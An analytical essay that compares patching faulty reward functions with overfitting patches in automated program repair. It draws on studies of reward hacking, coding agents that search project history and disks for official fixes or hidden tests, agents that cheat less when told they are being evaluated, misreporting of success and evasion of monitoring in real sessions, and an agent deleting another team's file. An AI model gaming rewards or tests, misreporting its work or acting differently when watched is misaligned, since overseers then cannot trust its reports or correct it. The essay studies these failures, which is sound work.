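# Does Patching a Reward Function Overfit the Way Automated Program Repair Does?

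## Reward functions, their faults and the idea of a patch

A reward patch is a correction that developers add to a reward function after seeing a trained AI system exploit a fault in it. The reward function is the formula, model or program that scores the system's behaviour during training, and a patch leaves the rest of it unchanged. In automated program repair, a branch of software engineering, researchers build tools that fix bugs in ordinary programs, usually by searching for an edit that makes a failing test pass. Since about 2015, they have also studied patches that pass every available test but are still wrong. Whether this work applies to reward patches depends on how developers build reward functions and how those functions go wrong.

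### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system (researchers call it an agent) acts in some environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher numbers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot that gets a positive number for moving a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. That number is the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions: for each situation, the policy gives a probability to every available action. One run through the environment is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

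return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training is a search through possible policies for one whose expected return is as high as possible. Nothing else enters the search, so two policies with the same return count as equally good even if the developers would be appalled by one of them.

A reward function rarely captures what people want. The owner of a household robot wants a clean, tidy house. The reward might measure visible clutter, which the robot can reduce by hiding things under the tables, as Dharna and colleagues point out. The function used in training is the proxy reward, and the objective people have in mind is the true reward. Usually nobody can write the true reward as a function. Researchers know it only in simulated experiments, where they choose it themselves.

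*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers settle for proxies because they are easier to measure or optimize. For example, a company that wants its recommender system to serve users' well-being cannot measure well-being, so it uses clicks or watch time. Pan and colleagues sort the faults of proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological fault replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as commuting time with speed. A proxy with a fault of scope measures the right quantity in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

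A faulty proxy does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments, and five led to policies with low true reward. One of the harmless cases was an Atari game in which the player flies a plane. The proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents flew further and so collected more points, which was the true reward.

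### The blocked on-ramp

One of the harmful cases has become a standard example. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where models of human drivers control most of the cars and a trained policy sets the acceleration of a few automated ones. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high mean speed across the cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Small neural networks trained on this proxy learned to bring the automated cars onto the highway while slowing the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and never let them merge.

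Stopping one car can raise the proxy, which is mean speed. In an invented example, one car merges and all 21 cars then drive at 20 metres per second, so the mean is 20. If that car stands still instead and the other 20 drive at 25, the mean rises to about 23.8, even though the commuter in the stopped car never gets home.

This is reward hacking: scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. "Badly" needs a threshold, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, get one from a reference policy, meaning a known and acceptable policy that may well be mediocre. (Their own name for it is the base policy.) Write J(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward R. A policy π that training has optimized for the proxy is reward hacking when

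J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

that is, when people would have been better off with the reference policy. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues took a common model of human driving as the reference. It scored −2.28 thousand on the true reward. A policy trained on mean speed alone scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93 thousand, so there was room to improve on human driving, and optimizing the proxy went the other way.

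Mean speed was still a reasonable choice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in ordinary driving, higher mean speed does go with shorter commutes. They define a proxy as a reward whose values correlate with those of the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving gives almost no evidence about how well the proxy matches the true reward in that situation. The two rewards can differ there by any amount and still meet the definition. Training moves the policy into such situations whenever the proxy reward is higher there.

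### From judgements to a reward

Designers can also leave the formula unwritten and collect judgements. An evaluator looks at two trajectories, or at two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two returns. In the form that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use, the probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

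P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = return of A − return of B

Let A be a run in which the automated car merges, and B a run in which it stays on the ramp. Suppose the evaluator prefers A, but the current reward gives A a return of 10 and B a return of 12. Then d is −2, and the formula gives the evaluator's choice a probability of only 0.12. Fitting adjusts the reward to make the choices people made more probable, by minimizing the negative logarithm of those probabilities, summed over all comparisons. If the adjustment lowers B's return from 12 to 8, d becomes +2, the probability of the evaluator's choice rises to 0.88, and this comparison's contribution to the sum falls from 2.13 to 0.13.

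The fit depends only on the difference between the two returns, so 110 and 108 would fit as well as 10 and 8. The comparison covers only runs A and B. If the car creeps along the ramp at walking pace in another run, C, the fitted reward could give C a high or low return without fitting the comparison any worse. When the reward is a neural network, C's return depends on how the network generalizes from the sampled behaviours, which are the ones overseers saw and judged.

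### What developers patch

Developers patch hand-written functions, learned reward models, and programs or rubrics that grade outputs. A hand-written function is the easiest to inspect. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) documents one for automated cars that smooth out stop-and-go traffic near a freeway exit:

r(t) = ‖v_des‖ − ‖v_des − v(t)‖ − α Σᵢ max[h_max − hᵢ(t), 0]

The reward starts with the desired velocity v_des and subtracts how far the actual velocity v(t) is from it. It also subtracts a penalty, weighted by α, for each automated car i whose gap hᵢ to the car in front is smaller than h_max, because following closely sets off the traffic waves. The document describes a hypothetical deployment and is already at version 0.6, with a changelog that covers a longer planning horizon, new oversight metrics and complaints from the people affected. A patch to a reward like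 this can be a single added term.

A learned reward model is usually a neural network fitted to human judgements, so developers can't fix a fault in it by editing a line of code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that did not. Models trained on it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, which reinforced the habit. To correct a fault like this, developers have to collect more judgements and retrain the reward model, or put a correction on top of it.

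For coding tasks, the reward often comes from a program that runs a test suite and rewards the agent if its code passes. Where tests can't judge the work, another language model can grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen coding problems in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then read the version-control system's stored files directly, then searched the disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in earlier training environments that did leak the answer. If so, closing a leak corrects the reward without undoing what a policy has already learned from it, and developers need to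 train the policy further to find out whether the correction works.

Measured rates of reward hacking in 2026 depend heavily on the test. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found much higher rates, from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. Its average rate ranged from 16.3% on one family of tasks to 82.5% on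 another.

Low rates should also be interpreted with care. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, presented as tentative, on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In one environment, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions.

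It is also unclear whether models are hacking more often over time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five suites of agent tasks generally rose across the model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though the rates also depend on which exploits each task exposes. Rogero finds mixed evidence that more capable models hack more often, but clearer evidence that they hack in more sophisticated ways.

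### Repairing a program from its tests

Automated program repair starts from a faulty program and a test suite, in which each test pairs an input with the output the program should give. *Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) describes the usual task, in which some tests pass, at least one fails, and the tool looks for an edit, preferably a small one, that makes them all pass. The failing tests demonstrate the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the edit should preserve. A search-based tool first ranks places in the code by how likely they are to be at fault, judging for instance by how much more often failing tests run them than passing tests do. It then generates candidate edits at those places and tests each one until it finds one that passes every test. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, makes its candidates by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of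 a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replacing one statement with another.

Gao and colleagues call the test suite an incomplete specification of what the program should do. For example, a function that should return the larger of two numbers might always return the first. It passes a test with inputs 5 and 3 but fails one with 2 and 7. A programmer could edit the function to return the second number whenever the first is 2. Both tests would then pass, but the function would still be wrong for 3 and 7. An edit that passes all the tests is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Researchers have measured how often plausible patches are wrong.

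Reward design has a similar loop, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as slow and ad hoc. A designer writes a proxy reward, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, and edits the reward by hand to remove the unwanted incentive. Their method instead learns a correction g from comparisons and adds it to the proxy, so the repaired reward is r_proxy + g. Behaviour that overseers judged bad but the proxy scored highly corresponds to the failing tests in program repair, and the comparisons that the proxy already gets right correspond to the passing tests.

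Suppose the designers of the traffic controller subtract a large penalty whenever a car stands still on the ramp. Every blocked run they have seen now scores badly, so the patch is plausible. It may also be correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting a few transitions (single steps of a trajectory) can be enough to recover the best achievable behaviour. But the controller may instead let the ramp car creep forward at walking pace, which avoids the penalty and keeps the highway fast but barely helps the commuter. The designers cannot tell from their evidence which will happen, just as passing the two tests did not show whether a function was correct or had a special case for the number 2.

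In both fields, people fix a fault using a finite sample of evidence, and the fix may not hold outside that sample. A repaired program receives whatever inputs its users happen to supply, but retraining on a repaired reward function is a search for high scores, so it will tend to settle on behavior that the patched function still rewards too highly.

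## Plausible but incorrect patches in program repair

Early papers on automated program repair usually counted a bug as fixed once the patched program passed its tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) reviewed those papers in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* and found that most had judged the patches with the same tests the tools had used to make them. From 2015 on, several groups checked such patches in other ways and found that most were wrong.

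A plausible patch passes every available test. It is correct if the patched program also behaves as intended on inputs the tests don't cover; otherwise, it is an overfitting patch. The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model overfits when it matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. In program repair, the tests that guided the repair serve as the training data.

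### Incomplete fixes and regressions

There are two ways for a patch to overfit, which Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, separate by dividing the program's inputs. Let I_bug be the inputs that the faulty program handles wrongly and I_correct the inputs that it handles correctly. Let R be the inputs in I_bug that the patch repairs and B the inputs in I_correct that it breaks. Then

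- the patch is an incomplete fix if R is only part of I_bug;
- the patch causes a regression if B is not empty.

A correct patch repairs all of I_bug and breaks nothing. A bad patch can be an incomplete fix and cause a regression as well.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy function. It should return x + 1 for whole numbers from 1 to 7, and x − 1 for all others. The faulty version stops too early:

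```
if (x > 0 && x < 5) return x + 1;
else return x - 1;
```

It gives wrong answers for 5, 6 and 7, so these three numbers make up I_bug. Here are four ways to rewrite the condition:

```
x > 0  && x < 8     correct
x > 0  && x < 7     incomplete fix: 7 is still wrong
x > 0  && x < 10    regression: 8 and 9 were right, now wrong
x > -1 && x < 7     both: 7 is still wrong, 0 is now wrong
```

The tests determine which of these patches are plausible. Suppose they cover the inputs 0, 1, 6 and 8. The faulty program fails only on 6, and changing its upper limit to either 7 or 8 makes it pass all four tests. If the tests cover 0, 1, 7 and 10 instead, they rule out the incomplete fix, a limit of 7, but limits of 8, 9 and 10 all pass. In both cases the correct patch is plausible, but so is at least one wrong patch.

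The worst incomplete fixes repair only the input in the failing test, like the special case for the number 2 in the function that should return the larger of two numbers. Yu and colleagues studied 224 bugs in Java programs and found that incomplete fixes and regressions were both common. Automatically generated tests help mainly to catch regressions, because they take their expected outputs from the old program, which is right only on I_correct.

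### Patches that deleted the faulty feature

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) was one of the first careful recounts of the bugs that repair tools had fixed. It examined the published patches of three tools: GenProg, RSRepair (which searches the same kinds of edits at random) and AE (which searches in a fixed order). On a benchmark of 105 bugs in large C programs, GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 bugs and AE's for 54. RSRepair's developers had reported fixes for all 24 bugs they tried.

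Qi and colleagues first ran the patched programs on the tests that the tools had used and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches failed even these tests, because the original test scripts were flawed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked whether the program had exited with code 0, the usual sign of success, but not whether the image was correct. The test script for the programming language php was itself written in php, and GenProg ran it on the patched version, so a patch that made php crash or quit early could count as a pass. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 php patches were plausible.

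Qi and colleagues call a check like the exit code a weak proxy. Like a bad proxy reward, it measures something that usually accompanies the right result, and a search for passing patches finds some that pass the check without producing that result.

They then examined each plausible patch to see whether it was correct.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only remove functionality |
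|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts patches that amount to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one early return or exit. Often, the bug was in a feature that only the failing test exercised, and removing the code that test ran made it pass without breaking any other test.

For example, libtiff contained a faulty check for integer overflow. The test suite included a case where the check wrongly raised an alarm, but none where it needed to raise one. The patches removed the check, reopening a security hole from an earlier version that let remote attackers run arbitrary code. Yu and colleagues would call this a regression, because the patches fixed the false alarms but removed the protection against dangerous inputs. Other patches disabled ordinary features, such as decompressing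 non-zero files.

Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much the other tools' more elaborate edits contributed. Kali deletes a line or block, forces an if-statement to go one way, or inserts a return. On the same 105 bugs, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2, and AE had matched Kali on both counts. On this benchmark, copying and replacing code gave the older tools no advantage over only removing functionality.

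The share of plausible patches that were wrong was 95% for GenProg, 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE. These rates are very high, although many of the patches are alternative fixes for the same few bugs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives the overfitting rate as 92% to 98%, but that range fits the share of bugs for which a tool produced no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg). That share includes bugs for which a tool found no plausible patch and so did not overfit. The better figure for overfitting is therefore 89% to 95%.

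### Judging patches with a second test suite

Qi and colleagues had to analyse each plausible patch in context. Smith and colleagues used a second test suite instead. They collected 998 buggy C programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in an introductory programming class. The assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

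Each task had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the task description. The researchers generated the other, mostly with a tool called KLEE, so that its tests ran every branch of a reference solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and held back the other to judge its patches.

In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) used the instructor's tests to try to repair 778 faulty programs. Each tool made 62,240 attempts, with different random seeds and different portions of the test suite. GenProg found a plausible patch for about 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for about 57%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. This figure is not comparable with the rates from Qi and colleagues, because a patch that fails even one valid held-out test overfits.

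People also overfit when they fix code with limited feedback. While they worked, the students could learn how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Their own final versions also failed some of the held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant.

One of the median programs shows how a bad patch gets through. The student's function failed to return an answer when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest, as in 8, 2, 6. GenProg worked from the six generated tests, and one of its patches began like this:

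```
if (n1==n2 || n1==n3 || (n3<n1 && n1<n2)) return n1;
if (n2<n1) return n3;
```

The second line returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Among the six tests, only 2, 0, 1 has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number is the median. The patch passes all six tests and gives the right answer for 8, 2, 6. But for 6, 2, 8 it returns 8, and for 8, 6, 2 it returns 2. The student's version handled both correctly.

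With the same tests but a different random seed, GenProg produced a second patch, which made the function return the third number if none of the earlier conditions applied. Smith and colleagues call the remaining equality checks in this version incorrect, but the checks cause no errors, because if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The second patch is correct for every input. Both patches passed all six tests, so chance determined which one GenProg found.

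GenProg and RSRepair work by trial and error. Another family of tools derives constraints from the tests and solves them, but these tools can also produce incorrect patches because the constraints come from the same incomplete tests. Such a tool treats the value of a suspicious expression as unknown and works out which values would make each test pass. A synthesizer then builds an expression that has those values. Suppose the tests require an expression to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both x and y − x satisfy that, but they differ on most other inputs.

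In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) ran four tools of this kind: Angelix, two versions of Angelix with other synthesizers, and an older tool called SemFix. They used some of the student programs and about 650 programs from an online programming contest, each of which also had two test suites. On the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one held-out test, as did 80% to 87% of the patches from each of the other tools. On the contest programs, the rates were 54% for Angelix and 68% to 87% for the others.

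Ye and colleagues give the result of this study as 73% to 81%. These figures are averages over the four tools, 73% on the contest programs and 81% on the student programs. Individual tools range from 54% to 87%. The true rates may be higher, since a wrong patch can also pass the second suite.

### What makes a patch overfit

Weak tests are the obvious cause of plausible but incorrect patches, and the experiments mostly support this. When Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and TrpAutoRepair only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, the patches from the smaller suites passed fewer held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, but suite size explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

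Adding a single well-chosen test can be enough to lead a repair tool to a correct patch. Le and colleagues describe a median function that Angelix repaired using the input 6, 2, 8. The resulting constraint required two conditions in the program to be false on that input, and Angelix satisfied it with a condition that was wrong on other inputs. When the researchers added the input 8, 2, 6, on which the second condition had to be true, Angelix found a correct patch.

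Across all the student programs, however, extra tests helped Angelix only a little. Its overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests, 79% with three quarters and 75% with all of them. Le and colleagues conclude that constraint-based tools depend less on the size of the test suite than trial-and-error tools do. Their results on the contest programs give some reason to doubt this, because Angelix's rate there fell from 88% with a quarter of the tests to 54% with all of them. These programs average about three repair tests each, so each test matters more.

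Patch quality also depends on where the tests come from. GenProg's patches were much worse when Smith and colleagues gave it the generated tests and judged the patches with the instructor's. Generated tests also hurt the two variants of Angelix, about 95% of whose patches then overfitted, but made little difference to Angelix itself. The generated tests run every branch of a reference solution, but they may hardly exercise a branch that exists only in a wrong patch, like the extra line in GenProg's median function.

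Better tests can't help if the tool can't produce the right edit. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the bugs for which it had produced wrong patches, after repairing the test scripts and adding tests that exposed each of those patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. When the researchers added tests against those as well, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't make the correct edits. A later tool, SPR, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's kinds of edit could correctly patch only 3 of those 20.

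It would seem natural, then, to let a tool try more kinds of edit. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined what happens. They took SPR and a related tool, Prophet, and varied how many places in the program the tools could change and which kinds of change they could make. This gave 16 search spaces for each of 69 bugs. (These are the 105 bugs from before, minus 36 that were really deliberate changes to a program's functionality.)

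For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one. In the parts of the spaces that the tools could search within 12 hours, there were typically hundreds of plausible patches for each correct one, and sometimes a thousand. Only php had far fewer, with tens for each correct patch. Long and Rinard attribute this to its test suite, which has at least ten times as many tests as any of the others.

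These ratios make it hard to find a correct patch by search alone. Suppose a space contains 300 plausible patches, one of which is correct. A tool that tries edits in random order and stops at the first plausible patch has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping at the correct one.

Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but SPR and Prophet often found correct patches for fewer bugs when searching them. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and they were more likely to find an incorrect but plausible patch before the correct one.

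The two tools still did far better than chance, because they use information besides the tests. SPR tries edits in an order that its developers set by hand. Prophet learned from past human patches what successful fixes tend to look like, and tries similar edits first. In their standard search spaces, which contained correct patches for 19 bugs, the first plausible patch was correct for 11 bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. So a tool can often pick the correct patch from hundreds that pass the same tests, if it has good information about what correct patches look like.

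Preferring small edits is not enough to prevent overfitting. GenProg trims each patch to the changes it needs to pass the tests, and its developers had suggested that this reduces overfitting. Smith and colleagues found no difference in overfitting between trimmed and untrimmed patches. They also tried combining several patches for the same bug by majority vote, but this helped only slightly at best because the patches were too similar.

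The program's quality before repair may also matter. A program that passes nearly all its tests has little left to fix and a lot of working behaviour to lose, and Smith and colleagues warn that repairing such programs is risky. In their results for TrpAutoRepair, the more tests a program passed before repair, the more likely the patch was to break held-out tests instead of fixing them. GenProg's results fit the warning less well. On average, its patches harmed programs that passed fewer than 75% of their tests and very slightly improved those above that level. It is safer to conclude that neither tool did much for programs that were already good. This matters for reward functions because a reward that developers choose to patch instead of replace probably already works in most situations.

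### Language models and SWE-bench

Language models have removed some of the old limits on program repair, because they can write any edit and use a description of the bug as well as the tests. But most systems still need a way to check their patches, usually a test suite.

The best-known benchmark for such systems is SWE-bench. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes it as 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects, each with a real bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time. The system gets no test that shows the problem. After it submits a patch, the benchmark runs hidden tests taken from the change the project's developers made to resolve the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people have checked.

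Because they can't see the hidden tests, many systems write their own tests from the description and use them to choose or improve their patches. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how well this works on 449 problems from the Verified subset. For each problem, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test. In each run, both systems used the same language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), both of which are now old.

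With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). Some of these failures may be due to the generated tests, which can be wrong as well as incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate bad patches from bad tests, because that would have meant examining many cases by hand.

The researchers then took the 220 problems on which Claude's patch had failed the generated test and let the model revise the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds. The revised patch passed in 22 cases, but 14 of these patches failed the hidden tests. That is an overfitting rate of 64%, almost three times the rate for patches that had passed at the first attempt. One explanation is that the patches that pass at the first attempt include most of the easy problems, while those that pass only after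 repeated attempts have had more chances to fit a poor test. The revisions also made some patches worse, so the net gain was five solved problems.

One case comes from Django, a web framework. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The revised patch converted values to JSON and displayed the empty-field placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test, which checked only one simple value. But the hidden test also included a value that JSON cannot represent, and required the page to show it in Python's notation. Judging by the bug report, the old code would have done this, so the patch fixed the reported fault but caused a regression.

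Withholding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether the patch had passed did not solve the problem. Fewer revised patches passed the generated test, but 13 of 18 still failed the hidden tests. When the researchers also withheld other hints, such as the line that seemed to be at fault, 8 of 14 failed. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Finally, Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the hidden tests. The overfitting rate dropped to 5.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (13 of 223) and 11.3% for GPT-4o (22 of 194). The remaining overfitting patches passed the tests for the new behaviour but failed older tests of existing behaviour, so they are regressions. However, these rates may understate overfitting, because hidden tests that guide the repair can no longer serve as an independent check. Only the older tests are left to catch a bad patch, so an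 incomplete fix that covers exactly the cases in the revealed tests would count as a success.

These results also show how much a system can overestimate its own success on SWE-bench. If the Claude-based system had counted every patch that passed its generated tests as a solution, its total would have been 229 solved problems, 28% more than the 179 the benchmark confirmed. For GPT-4o the excess would have been 49%. Both models are well behind current ones, and newer models may write better tests as well as better patches.

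The public leaderboards avoid this error by using the hidden tests. But hidden tests are also a finite sample, so the leaderboards count plausible patches, some of which may be wrong. Martinez and Franch, who studied 178 leaderboard entries, discuss concerns about patch quality and note that submitters do not have to explain how they got their results. A model can also pass the hidden tests without solving the problem if it finds the official fix in the project's files, as Gui's experiments showed.

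## What it means for a reward patch to overfit

Researchers judge a patch to a program by running the patched program on tests that the repair tool did not see. A reward function, by contrast, affects people through the policy that developers train on it. The terms of program repair therefore carry over to reward patches with training as an extra step.

| Program repair | Reward repair |
|---|---|
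| Faulty program | Proxy reward that a policy has exploited |
| Failing test | Judgement that the proxy contradicts |
| Passing test | Judgement that the proxy already agrees with |
| Patch that passes all tests | Correction that makes the reward agree with all collected judgements |
| Hidden tests | True return of the policy that training on the patched reward produces |

Comparing the patched reward with the true reward on behaviours that nobody has judged would count errors that never affect what the policy does. It would also give a single error that decides the outcome no more weight than any other.

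### Plausible, correct and overfitting

Let r be the proxy reward, g the patch, and π_g the policy that training produces from r + g. As before, J(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward R. Let π* be the best available policy under R. Then the patch g is

- plausible if r + g ranks every pair of behaviours in the collected judgements as the overseers did;
- correct if it is plausible and J(π_g, R) equals J(π*, R), or comes close enough for the purpose;
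- overfitting if it is plausible and J(π_g, R) falls short of that.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a misspecified reward almost the same way, as one whose optimal policy has a lower true return than π*. Their definition assumes that training finds the optimal policy, but in practice it may not.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking implies a weaker standard, under which π_g only has to do as well as the reference policy. A patch can meet this standard and still overfit.

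### Five ways to use an on-ramp

An invented example shows how this happens. Take the traffic controller whose proxy is mean speed, and suppose it can choose among five behaviours:

- A stops the automated car on the ramp for good.
- B drives as people do and merges at once. This is the reference policy.
- C creeps along the ramp at walking pace.
- D slows down on the ramp, waits for a gap and merges smoothly.
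- E merges and then drives slowly on the highway.

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy | Patch: A lowered to 1 | Same patch, if C's proxy value had been 1 | Patch: penalty of 9 on A, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training picks | | A | C | D | B |
| True value of the pick | | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

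Training on the original proxy produces A. Overseers compare A with B and prefer B, and this is the only evidence anyone collects. The developers lower A's proxy value to 1, just below B's, which makes the patch plausible. Training on the patched proxy produces C, whose true value is 1. That is better than A but worse than the reference policy, so the controller is still reward hacking and the patch is an incomplete fix.

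Suppose C's proxy value had been 1 from the start. The developers would have had the same evidence and made the same patch, but training would have produced D, the best of the five behaviours. Comparing A with B cannot distinguish these two cases. Whether the patch is correct depends on C's proxy value, which nobody had looked at.

The developers might instead penalize something that A does, such as slowing down on the ramp, which C and D also do. With a penalty of 9, B ranks first, so the controller no longer does worse than the reference policy. But the patch causes a regression, because the old proxy correctly rated D above B and the new one rates D last. A smaller penalty would not avoid this, because it must exceed 8 to put A below B, and any penalty above 3 also puts D below B.

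A regression like this is harder to detect than one in a program. When a repaired program loses a feature, its users notice. But the traffic controller had never done D, because training on the old proxy produced A, so people would see only that the true value rose from 0 to 2.

### Training searches for the remaining faults

Retraining searches for high-scoring behaviour, so even a rare fault in a reward can determine which behaviour it produces. A user of a program that fails on one input in a thousand sees it fail about once in a thousand runs. But if a reward overrates one behaviour in a thousand, and that behaviour has the highest score of all, successful training will always produce it.

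Programs face a similar search when someone attacks them, as with the security hole that the libtiff patches reopened. Some repair tools now include this kind of search. The tool in *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) looks for patches that pass the tests while generating new inputs that might make those patches crash. It discards any patch that crashes and adds the new input to the tests. The method can only catch crashes, because it has no correct outputs to check against for the generated inputs. Reward repair has the same difficulty. Retraining finds behaviour that the patched reward scores highly, but someone still has to judge whether that behaviour is bad.

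AI safety researchers call what happened with C a "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's article of that name argues that if a system's best option is X and its designers penalize X, its new best option is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. This is because similar options often score well for the same reason X did. In Arbital's example, programmers penalize an AI for giving people heroin to make them happy, so it gives them cocaine instead. When they penalize every drug on the official schedule, it starts to research a new one.

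The argument requires that the system search for options that score well, and that there be too many options for the designers to list all the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is nearly equivalent. The five-behaviour example is also small enough to check. A second round of patching would lower C's score, and training would then find D. Arbital claims that in real settings the rounds of patching continue, because every increase in the system's abilities adds new options.

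A comment on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real case, quoting the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on his program Eurisko. Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. It used warships as tenders, and these could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules so that swapping took longer. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, and one new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

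Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe repeated hand-editing as the common response to reward hacking, although one commenter on Arbital's page doubts that anyone will build systems by maximizing a flawed goal and listing exceptions, because the approach looks hopeless from the start. The better reply to Arbital is that a patch doesn't have to be a list. In the LessWrong post's example, a cleaning robot's owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and the question is whether the robot could learn from these patches not to break vases at all. A correction that a neural network fits to judgements might generalize in this way, or it might generalize too far, as the penalty that ruled out D did.

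### Judgements are noisy, and so are some tests

Unlike a test, an overseer may not give the same verdict every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an overseer comparing B (true value 2) with A (true value 0) would wrongly prefer A about 12% of the time. For B and C, whose true values differ by only 1, the overseer would prefer the worse one about 27% of the time.

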